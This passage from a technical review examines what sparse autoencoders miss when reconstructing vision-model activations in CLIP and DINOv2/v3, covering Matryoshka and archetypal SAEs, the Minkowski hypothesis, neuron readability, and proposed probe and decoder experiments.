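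Engels and colleagues had somewhat more success predicting the error from other parts of the network. SAE reconstructions of earlier components predicted 6% to 10% of the total error at one layer. An SAE's reconstruction of the same activation predicted half of the nonlinear error, but this result is less impressive because the nonlinear error is partly calculated from that reconstruction.

### Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP

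Zaigrajew and colleagues changed the training loss instead. Like the Matryoshka SAE that Pach and colleagues used, theirs reconstructs each CLIP vector from nested groups of features, but each group consists of the strongest features on that image instead of a fixed part of the dictionary. The group sizes $k_1 < k_2 < \dots < k_h$ are powers of two, up to the size of the dictionary, and the loss is

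$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \alpha_i\, \|x - \hat{x}_i\|^2$$

where $\hat{x}_i$ uses the $k_i$ strongest features. The few strongest features have to give a rough reconstruction on their own, and weaker ones then add detail. There is no L1 penalty to shrink the strengths. After training, researchers can drop the limit and let the SAE use as many features as it needs for each image.

The weights $\alpha_i$ can be either all equal or larger for the sparser reconstructions ("reverse weighting"). The table shows ImageNet results for dictionaries eight times as wide as the CLIP vector. The third column follows from the share of features that are off, which Zaigrajew and colleagues report. The last column shows how often a linear probe gave the same answer on the reconstruction as on the original.

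| SAE | Features off | Active features per dimension | FVU | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.001 | 55.3% | 3.6 | 0.002 | 99.5% |
| L1, λ = 0.003 | 64.9% | 2.8 | 0.004 | 99.4% |
| TopK, k = 64 | 95.0% | 0.4 | 0.172 | 93.0% |
| TopK, k = 256 | 90.0% | 0.8 | 0.011 | 98.7% |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | 74.8% | 2.0 | 0.002 | 99.5% |
| Matryoshka, reverse weighting | 82.9% | 1.4 | 0.007 | 98.7% |

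With equal weights, the Matryoshka SAE is as accurate as the better L1-trained SAE, with 44% fewer active features. Its FVU of 0.007 is less remarkable than it seems, because the dictionary is so wide that the 17% of features that are active still outnumber the vector's dimensions. The TopK SAE with $k = 256$ has a slightly higher error, but about 40% fewer active features and the same probe agreement.

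An SAE limited to 64 active features out of several thousand should have about 99% of them off, but the figure in the table's TopK rows is 95%. The most likely explanation is that Zaigrajew and colleagues turned off the limit for this measurement. If so, the probe agreement for these SAEs may also depend on more than 64 or 256 features.

A smaller experiment provides better evidence for the method. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with only two levels, 128 and 256, and compared them with TopK SAEs with $k = 128$ and $k = 256$. The Matryoshka SAEs were about as sparse as the TopK SAE with $k = 128$ and about as accurate as the more accurate of the two TopK SAEs. Their advantage grew with wider dictionaries. Nested training therefore seems to use a given number of features more efficiently, but it doesn't avoid the trade-off between error and sparsity.

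### Archetypal SAEs

Archetypal SAEs give up some freedom in exchange for more reproducible dictionaries. The DINOv2 dictionary that Fel and colleagues built from weighted averages of cluster centres is one of them. The averages approximate the condition that every direction $d_i$ lies in the convex hull of the activations:

$$d_i \in \operatorname{conv}(A)$$

The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to one.

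An extra condition can't lower the smallest error that a dictionary of a given size can reach, but may raise it. It does make the error easier to study, because a reproducible dictionary should miss roughly the same things each time it is trained. The DINOv2 dictionary has an FVU of under 0.12 with only eight active features per token, which suggests that any increase in error is tolerable.

### The Minkowski hypothesis

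After studying this dictionary, Fel and colleagues began to doubt that sparse directions are the right description of DINOv2. If a network packs many independent features into limited space, their directions should be as close to perpendicular as possible. But during training, the dictionary's directions became more aligned with each other than random ones. Some pairs, such as the features for white shirts and black shirts, were almost exact opposites. Within a single image, the patch tokens formed smooth, low-dimensional sets, even after the researchers removed the components that encode position.

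These signs have other explanations. Fel and colleagues point out that an SAE can reduce squared error by placing more directions where the activations vary most. The archetypal condition could add to this because it builds directions from averages of real activations, and averages of similar activations are also similar.

Their alternative is the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. It starts from a collection of archetypes, which are points in activation space, divided into groups called tiles. Each tile $T_i$ defines a polytope $P_i$, the convex hull of its archetypes. The Minkowski sum $P_1 \oplus P_2$ contains every point that results from adding a point of $P_1$ to a point of $P_2$. The hypothesis has two conditions:

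$$\mathcal{X} = P_1 \oplus P_2 \oplus \dots \oplus P_m, \qquad x = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_{j \in T_i} z_{ij}\, a_j$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of activations, $a_j$ is an archetype, and $S$ is the small set of tiles active for $x$. Within each active tile, the weights $z_{ij}$ are non-negative and sum to one. A patch of a rabbit might combine a point near "rabbit" in a tile for animals, a point between "left" and "right" in a tile for position, and a point near "foreground" in a tile for depth.

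An SAE sets no limit on how strong a feature can be. Under this hypothesis, a token can't be more than 100% rabbit, and being more rabbit means being less of the other animals. The hypothesis would also explain some of the error. Suppose a tile has ten archetypes at right angles to each other. Reconstructing a token at one archetype takes a single feature, but reconstructing an equal mixture of all ten takes ten. An SAE with eight active features would miss two of them, or 20% of the squared length. The SAE could learn extra features for common mixtures, but not for every mixture. The error should then be largest on tokens that lie between archetypes, which researchers could check.

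The main theoretical argument comes from attention. For each token, an attention head computes weights $\alpha_j$ that are positive and sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of a set of value vectors $v_j$. The output therefore lies in the convex hull of those vectors. A linear map moves the hull but keeps the weights, and the layer then adds the outputs of its $H$ heads:

$$y = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{(h)} \sum_j \alpha_{h,j}\, v_{h,j}$$

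Each head contributes a point from its own polytope, so $y$ lies in their Minkowski sum.

This is correct for one image, but the hypothesis needs archetypes that are shared across images. The value vectors are calculated from each image's own tokens, so every image has different polytopes, and the argument doesn't establish that they have archetypes in common. The residual stream also contains the outputs of feed-forward networks, which aren't weighted averages. DINOv2's training could encourage tokens to become mixtures of shared landmarks, because it compares the student and the teacher through soft assignments to 128,000 learned prototypes, with separate sets for whole images and for patches. But the prototypes act on the output of an additional small network, so they needn't correspond to points in the token space.

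Fel and colleagues present three pieces of evidence from the last layer of DINOv2-B, which they call preliminary. In one, a straight line between two tokens quickly leaves the region where real tokens are found, while a path through neighbouring tokens stays close to it. The path is bound to stay close because it consists of real tokens. The straight line's departure is awkward for the hypothesis, because a Minkowski sum of convex sets is itself convex and so contains every straight line between two of its points. The result fits the hypothesis only if different tokens use different tiles, which makes the whole set a union of several such sums.

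They also reconstructed each image's tokens as weighted averages of a few archetypes fitted to that image. Ten archetypes were enough to get a lower error than the SAE. That is striking for such a strict method, but the comparison favours it because it gets ten new vectors for every image, while the SAE uses one dictionary for all of them. Ten points also span at most nine dimensions, so a principal component analysis of the same image with nine components would do at least as well. A small gap between archetypes and principal components would support the hypothesis, because it would mean that restricting tokens to a convex hull adds almost no error.

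The last piece of evidence is that archetypes tend to be active in groups, which could correspond to tiles. The SAE features of the same model showed no such groups, and sorting a matrix by clusters tends to make it look blocky, so the groups need to be compared with those in shuffled data.

Even if the hypothesis is true, activations from one layer may not be enough to identify the tiles. For example, a regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of two triangles and also of three line segments, so someone who sees only the hexagon can't tell whether it comes from two concepts with three options each or three concepts with two. Fel and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity is general, and suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to resolve it. A dictionary could therefore reconstruct the activations perfectly and still divide them into the wrong concepts.

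### Reading the neurons directly

There is a way to have no reconstruction error at all, which is not to train a dictionary. A feed-forward layer's output is already a sum over its neurons. With $a_i$ for the activation of neuron $i$ and $u_i$ for the vector of weights through which it acts, the output is exactly

$$y = \sum_i a_i\, u_i + b$$

Most researchers gave up on reading neurons one by one because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that they gave up too early. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, was among the researchers who first tried to reverse engineer InceptionV1. A famous neuron in that network responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, which looked like two concepts sharing one neuron. Cammarata now thinks it detects V-shaped outlines. It also responds to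 foxes and to V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes lower its activation.

Cammarata blames most of the confusion on weak tools and on InceptionV1's architecture. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% are with later improvements to the architecture and the same size and training data. The neurons that still seem mixed mostly started with one feature and added related ones, whereas superposition would group unrelated things. For example, one language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

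The figures for language models are lower and more tentative. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In GPT-2 XL, about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning, although a 2023 project by Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons. According to the blog thezvi, the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

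Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is also sceptical. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Nanda calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nanda also worries that people may understand part of what a neuron does with no guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron for pointed objects could do something quite different when combined with another neuron.

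Nanda's worry about completeness is a version of the reconstruction problem. Suppose someone predicts each neuron's activation from its written description and gets $\hat{a}_i$. The part of the layer's output that the descriptions fail to explain is

$$\sum_i (a_i - \hat{a}_i)\, u_i$$

An SAE has this kind of error as well as reconstruction error, because descriptions of its features are also imperfect. Reading neurons instead avoids the reconstruction error, but the total error could still be larger if neurons are harder to describe than features. For example, "V-shaped outlines" may describe the strongest activations of the cat-and-car neuron but account for little of its weak ones.

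The sum is also exact only if it includes every neuron. A short explanation has to leave out the weaker neurons, and their contributions become an error like an SAE's. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons in language models are as sparse a basis as SAE features, which suggests that an explanation built from neurons needn't be longer than one built from SAE features. If the same is true of vision models, there is much less reason to train a dictionary on feed-forward layers.

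The residual stream of a vision transformer is harder to handle this way because its coordinates aren't neurons in this sense and attention heads supply part of the sum. Pach and colleagues tested single coordinates of the class token, so the poor scores they found for CLIP's "neurons" aren't strong evidence against Cammarata. The figure of 99% to 100% for InceptionV1 applies to a network with a changed architecture, so it doesn't show how readable the neurons of an existing CLIP or DINOv2 model are. Researchers could find out by keeping only the strongest neurons in a feed-forward layer and comparing the resulting FVU with that of an SAE with the same number of active features.

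## Does the error contain texture, position and other fine image detail?

The error probably contains some fine image detail, but the evidence is indirect. Dictionaries have features for textures, curves and positions, so this information can't all be in the error. Still, an SAE might represent only a curve's rough orientation, or only that a patch is on the left, and leave the exact angle or column in the error. The fraction of variance unexplained can't show whether this happens, because it measures only the error's size.

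### Variance and information

Suppose position accounts for 1% of the variance in a model's patch tokens. An SAE can drop position completely and still explain 99% of the variance. Later layers may depend on that 1%, and they can read it easily if little else varies along the same direction. Let $S$ be the variance that position contributes along a direction, and $M$ the variance of everything else along it. If both are Gaussian, one measurement along that direction gives

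$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{M}\right)$$

bits of information about position. When $S$ is 100 times $M$, this is 3.3 bits, whether $S$ is half of the total variance or a thousandth of it. Squared error, by contrast, depends only on the size of what is missing.

Measuring the error along one direction is more informative. If $w$ is the weight vector of a linear probe for position, the share of the probe's output that the SAE misses is

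$$\text{FVU}_w = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,(w \cdot e)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big(w \cdot (x - \mu)\big)^2}$$

In the example, this is 1 for position even though the overall FVU is 0.01. Researchers could calculate it for any existing SAE using only a trained probe.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that its SAE explains 99.78% of the variance in patch activations, and concludes from this that the features preserve most of the information. They may well do so, but explained variance doesn't establish it. Each activation has 768 dimensions, so an average direction holds 0.13% of the variance, and the missing 0.22% equals the variance of about 1.7 average directions. The weakest directions hold far less than the average, so the SAE could be missing many of them completely.

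A large error can also contain nothing new. For example, if an L1 penalty makes every feature's activation too small, the error contains information about dogs and grass that the activations already contain. The useful test is therefore whether the error contains information that the features lack.

### The angle of a curve

Suppose a network represents a curve's orientation $\theta$ as the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ on a circle. The dictionary has $N$ features with evenly spaced directions, and only the nearest one is active. Let $\delta$ be the angle between the curve and that feature. The best strength for the feature is $\cos\delta$, which leaves an error with a squared length of $\sin^2\delta$. The angle $\delta$ can't exceed $a = \pi/N$, so if all orientations are equally common, the average squared error is

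$$\frac{1}{a}\int_0^a \sin^2\delta \, d\delta = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\sin 2a}{4a}$$

The points have length one and average to zero, so this is also the FVU. The last column gives the average distance between the curve's orientation and the active feature's.

| Features on the circle | FVU | Average angle missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.2% | 22.5° |
| 8 | 5.0% | 11.3° |
| 16 | 1.3% | 5.6° |
| 32 | 0.3% | 2.8° |

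With eight features, the SAE explains 95% of the variance, but the active feature is still off by 11° on average. Doubling the number of features halves this angle but cuts the squared error to about a quarter, so the FVU understates the remaining imprecision.

The error contains the fine angle information that the active feature omits. Take a feature at 45° and two curves, one at 35° and one at 55°. Both activate the feature with strength $\cos 10° = 0.985$, so their codes are identical. Their errors both have length 0.174 but point in opposite directions. The strength depends on how far the curve is from the feature's angle, but not on which side. Even that distance is hard to infer from the strength in practice, since a slightly fainter curve would lower it just as much.

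A linear probe on the error alone would barely detect this. With eight features, it could explain only 5% of the variance in $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, because the same error corresponds to different angles depending on which feature is active. An upward error means the curve is rotated slightly anticlockwise from the active feature if that feature is at 0°, and slightly clockwise if it is at 180°. The probe therefore needs both the error and the feature strengths.

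The SAE can avoid this loss by combining two neighbouring features, which can reproduce any angle between them exactly. With eight features, though, adding the second one reduces the squared error by at most 15% of the curve's squared length, and the SAE may instead activate a feature for something else in the patch. So this kind of error is more likely when the SAE allows few active features.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained L1 SAEs on points from a circle, a simple example of a manifold. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface formed by the activations for one continuous property. The SAEs divided the circle into arcs, and the loss kept falling slowly as the dictionary grew to dozens of features. Michaud and colleagues worry that SAEs could use features on common manifolds in this way instead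 of learning rarer features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million features learned only 3 million distinct things.

By the table's formula, a ninth orientation feature lowers the squared error by about one percentage point, from 5.0% to 4.0%. A feature for an equally strong texture would remove all of the texture's error whenever it appeared. So, as a rough estimate, if the texture is more than 100 times rarer than curves, the ninth orientation feature reduces the total error more, and the texture is left out of the reconstruction. But when Michaud and colleagues also let the distance from the centre vary, the SAEs stopped dividing the manifold into pieces and the loss levelled off early. They don't know which case is closer to real activations.

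### Curves and lighting in real networks

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) looked for such manifolds in vision models. Their dictionaries group directions into blocks and keep only the blocks that are strongest overall. Within an active block, every coordinate can take any value, so one block can represent both that a curve is present and which way it faces.

In InceptionV1, a single block with 16 dimensions stayed active for curves of every orientation. Fel and colleagues conclude that the known curve neurons and SAE features each respond to one part of the same continuous structure. This structure is more complicated than a circle, because the block's output traces several loops at once as a synthetic curve turns through 360°. The loop that winds round once accounts for 59% of the variance, the one that winds twice for 18%, and the one that winds three times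 for 12%. Noise of matching size gave only 0.04% for each of the two faster loops, so they aren't an artefact of the analysis.

The faster loops make fine angles harder to cover. If loop $\omega$ has a share $w_\omega$ of the squared length, a feature aimed at one orientation misses

$$1 - \Big(\sum_\omega w_\omega \cos \omega\delta\Big)^2$$

of the response to a curve that differs by $\delta$. With the three loops in the measured proportions, and one active feature as before, eight features miss about 12% on average and 32 features miss 0.9%. The corresponding figures for a plain circle were 5% and 0.3%. Real SAEs can use several features per location, so they may do better than this.

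*Structuring Sparsity* also reports manifolds for lighting in DINOv3. The researchers rendered twelve 3D models while moving the sun around them. One block tracked how much light reached the object and another the amount of cast shadow, whatever the object was. Across the dictionary, blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when they could use 16. A single SAE feature has one direction, so an SAE has to use several features to represent a typical block's content or leave part of it in the error.

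If a researcher can't find a curve's exact orientation in any single SAE feature, it may still be spread over many features rather than left in the error. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, point out that an SAE with an accurate reconstruction must preserve the geometry of the activations somehow. In their experiments, mostly on language models and artificial data, SAEs often spread a manifold over many overlapping features. On artificial data with known manifolds, an SAE captured only 53% of each manifold's variance, compared with 93% to 97% for the block methods. But this test counted only a few of the SAE's features per manifold, so its other features may have captured the rest.

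Feature strengths can also reflect gradual changes. In *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, a blog post about DINOv3's class token, one strawberry feature gets stronger as a single strawberry gets larger, while another responds more to small or numerous strawberries. Cutting the large strawberry open lowered the first feature's strength from 0.511 to 0.067. This dictionary therefore retains some information about size, number and shape, even though each image has only one token.

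### Position across DINOv2's layers

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel and colleagues trained linear decoders to identify which of DINOv2-B's 256 patches a token came from. Accuracy was almost perfect in the early layers and stayed high until layer 8, then fell sharply. Fewer directions encoded position in deeper layers, and by the final layers these directions lay close to a two-dimensional plane.

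The collapse doesn't mean that position has disappeared. A plane has room for a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, and a linear classifier can in principle tell all 256 places apart. If place $k$ has the point $p_k$ in the plane, the classifier can give it the score

$$p_k \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\|p_k\|^2$$

which is highest for the point nearest to the token. This fails when image content shifts tokens by more than the distance between neighbouring points. The last layers therefore probably still contain a patch's rough position, though no longer its exact place in the grid.

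An SAE trained on activations from before layer 8 could therefore lose exact positions. The last layer contains mostly rough positions, so those are mainly what an SAE trained there could lose. Even in that layer, position corresponds mainly to the third to fifth principal components within a single image, so an SAE that ignored it would have noticeably higher squared error.

The three always-active features for left, right and bottom in the last-layer dictionary fit this. They may even be enough to represent every position in the image. If the decoder's constant vector corresponds to the top centre, adding some "left" or "right" and some "bottom" gives every other position. This works only if the feature strengths vary smoothly with position, which a probe on those strengths could check. The SAE uses some features for position even though only eight are active per token on average, so it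 is unlikely to leave all the position information in the error.

The evidence is mixed on whether the error in the earlier layers contains position information. The position detectors in those layers together cover the grid, but in one of the residual replacement model's diagrams, the previous layer's error also fed into a feature for the left side of an object. That error may have supplied the position or something else about the object.

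### How much detail patch tokens contain

The error can only contain detail that is in the activation to begin with. One way to find out how much is there is to train a decoder that turns patch tokens back into an image. *Motion Beyond Pixels* reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 30.28 dB for images decoded from DINOv3 features. With pixel values between 0 and 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\text{mean squared error}}$$

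so 30.28 dB corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 3% of the brightness range. The features had also been through a dense autoencoder that compressed them about 32-fold, which makes the result more impressive.

This is good evidence that patch tokens contain a lot of detail, but it probably overstates how much for ordinary photographs. The images came from robot videos, and the researchers fine-tuned the decoder on their own data. For later frames of a video, they also gave the decoder information from the first frame to restore texture that DINO features don't fully preserve. This may have raised the score. The texture that DINO features lose is already missing from the activations, so it can't be in an SAE's error. PSNR also has the same weakness as explained variance. A faint fabric texture that changes pixel values by only 1% or 2% could disappear with little effect on the score.

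The amount of detail depends on the encoder. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) describes training a decoder for each of several well-known vision encoders. Reconstructions were better for encoders that take higher-resolution images and for those trained on vision-based objectives. This supports the expectation that DINO-style models have more local detail for an SAE to miss than CLIP does. However, the comparison scored decoded images by their CLIP and SigLIP similarity to the originals, which may not be very sensitive to fine texture.

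*Playing with Vision Embeddings* adds a little to the evidence that class tokens contain less information about layout. It generated images to match the DINOv3 class tokens of photographs, and objects in these images tended to be misplaced or duplicated, though the post attributes much of this to the generation method.

### Tasks that survive an imperfect reconstruction

In *Line of Sight* (2025), researchers replaced all the image tokens at one layer of a vision-language model with SAE reconstructions, and accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks fell only slightly. The SAEs therefore probably kept the main content of the images. But a question about what is happening in a picture may not depend on its textures or exact positions. Attention could also have copied some of the relevant details before that layer into the text tokens, which the researchers didn't replace.

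*Structuring Sparsity* measures how much error three tasks can tolerate. The researchers rounded DINOv3's patch activations more and more coarsely and passed them to linear probes trained on the original activations. Classification and segmentation hardly changed until the rounding error reached about 20% of the variance. Depth estimation lost more than 5% of its accuracy once the error exceeded about 10%. The researchers use these levels as targets for reconstruction accuracy.

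An SAE that meets the target could still do more damage than rounding. Suppose the rounding error is 20% of the variance and is spread evenly over all 768 directions. Each direction receives noise equal to $0.20/768 = 0.026\%$ of the variance. If position accounts for 1% of the variance, all of it along one direction, a probe can still explain $1/(1 + 0.026) \approx 97\%$ of the differences in position. An SAE that drops only that direction has an error of 1% but loses all the position information.

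Fel and colleagues also trained new probes on the feature strengths of SAEs and block dictionaries. These did better than probes on the original activations at classification. At segmentation and depth, they came close to the original probes but didn't beat them. Performance on all three tasks improved as more features or blocks were allowed to be active. We would expect this pattern if the error contained local detail that segmentation and depth need but classification doesn't. The gap in segmentation and depth could also arise because a probe with tens of thousands of inputs is harder to train well on a limited number of labelled images.

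### What a direct test would look like

The obvious tests are to decode images with and without the error, and to train probes for position, colour, texture or depth on the error. No one seems to have published either test for vision SAEs, although the necessary tools already exist.

Gu and colleagues come closest to testing this, since they decode edited patch tokens into images. But they keep the SAE's error in the tokens, so it is present in both the edited and the unedited images, and comparing them doesn't show what the error contains. Decoding the same photograph from $x$ and then from $\hat{x}$ would show what is lost when the error is removed.

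That comparison has two pitfalls. A decoder trained on real activations may produce poor images from $\hat{x}$ because $\hat{x}$ is unlike its training data, so researchers should train a second decoder on reconstructions. If the second decoder restores the texture, the information was in $\hat{x}$. A decoder can also add plausible detail that isn't in $\hat{x}$. It may draw fur because the features indicate a dog, so researchers should compare specifics, such as where the spots are on a particular dog.

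An image decoded from $e$ alone would be hard to interpret, since an error vector doesn't resemble any activation the decoder was trained on. It would be better to decode $\hat{x} + \alpha e$ while raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and watch which details appear. Adding an error from a different patch would be a useful check. If that sharpens the image just as much, the sharpening comes from making the vector look more like a typical activation, not from the content of the error.

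### An experiment that would decide it

Rendered images, like those with the moving sun, would be best for this because texture and colour tend to occur together in photographs. Researchers could change the texture's orientation or scale, or the object's colour or position, one at a time while holding everything else fixed. They would need SAEs at several depths, since DINOv2's position code changes so much after layer 8. Using a model trained with registers would keep high-norm tokens from dominating the error.

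For each property, the researchers would train one probe on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and another on both $\hat{x}$ and the error $e$. The second probe's improvement over the first measures what the error adds. They should use both linear probes and small neural networks, because the meaning of an error can depend on which feature is active, as in the circle example. They should also hold out whole images for testing.

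Some SAEs for CLIP have larger errors on central patches, so a probe for position could tell the centre from the edges by the error's length, even if the error's direction contained no position information. Scaling every error to the same length would remove this clue. Shifting the scene within the frame would help separate a patch's position from what it shows.

The researchers should also check whether the error is predictable from the features. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) studies the connector that passes image embeddings to a language model. It trains a network to recover the original patch embeddings from the connector's output, and maps the remaining error on each patch to show where information was lost. The same kind of network could be trained to predict $x$ from an SAE's feature strengths. Any error this network corrects, such as shrinkage, is not due to information missing from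 the features. A map of the remaining error could then show whether it is concentrated on textured surfaces and object edges.

A study would need to compare the autoencoder's error with other errors of equal size to show that sparsity caused even a clear loss of texture. Any approximation with a 10% error loses something.

| Comparison, with the same error size as the SAE | What it would mean if the SAE lost more of a property |
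|---|---|
| Original activation plus random noise | The SAE's error affects this property more than a random error would |
| Reconstruction from the strongest principal components | The loss isn't explained by the property having little variance |
| Reconstruction from a dense autoencoder | Sparsity, and not just training on squared error, causes the loss |

The dense autoencoder has to be nonlinear, because a linear one trained on squared error learns the same subspace as principal component analysis (PCA) and would repeat the second comparison.

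*Motion Beyond Pixels* already uses part of this design. Besides the pictures, it reports scores for small depth and segmentation decoders that the researchers trained on original DINOv3 features and then froze. The depth column gives the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. The segmentation columns give the overlap between predicted and true regions.

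| Features | Mean squared error | Depth | Segmentation, all classes | Segmentation, handled object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 97.8% | 92.0% | 69.8% |
| Dense autoencoder | 0.101 | 97.2% | 91.0% | 65.9% |
| PCA | 0.397 | 68.7% | 87.5% | 54.7% |

The dense autoencoder loses one point of segmentation quality overall but almost four on the object the robot is handling, so an average over all classes can hide a larger loss on the class that matters most. PCA does much worse, but its error is about four times as large, so the table doesn't show whether it loses different information or just more of it. Keeping enough principal components to match the dense autoencoder's error would answer that, and adding an SAE with the same error would provide the missing test.

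Researchers could first try a simpler check that needs no probes or decoders. They could rotate a synthetic curve in small steps, as they did to find curve detectors, and record the SAE's error at each step. If the error contains the fine angle, it should be smallest when the curve matches a feature's preferred orientation and largest halfway between two features. The error's direction should also reverse each time the curve passes a preferred orientation. If the error shows no such pattern, the active features probably already combine to represent the exact angle.
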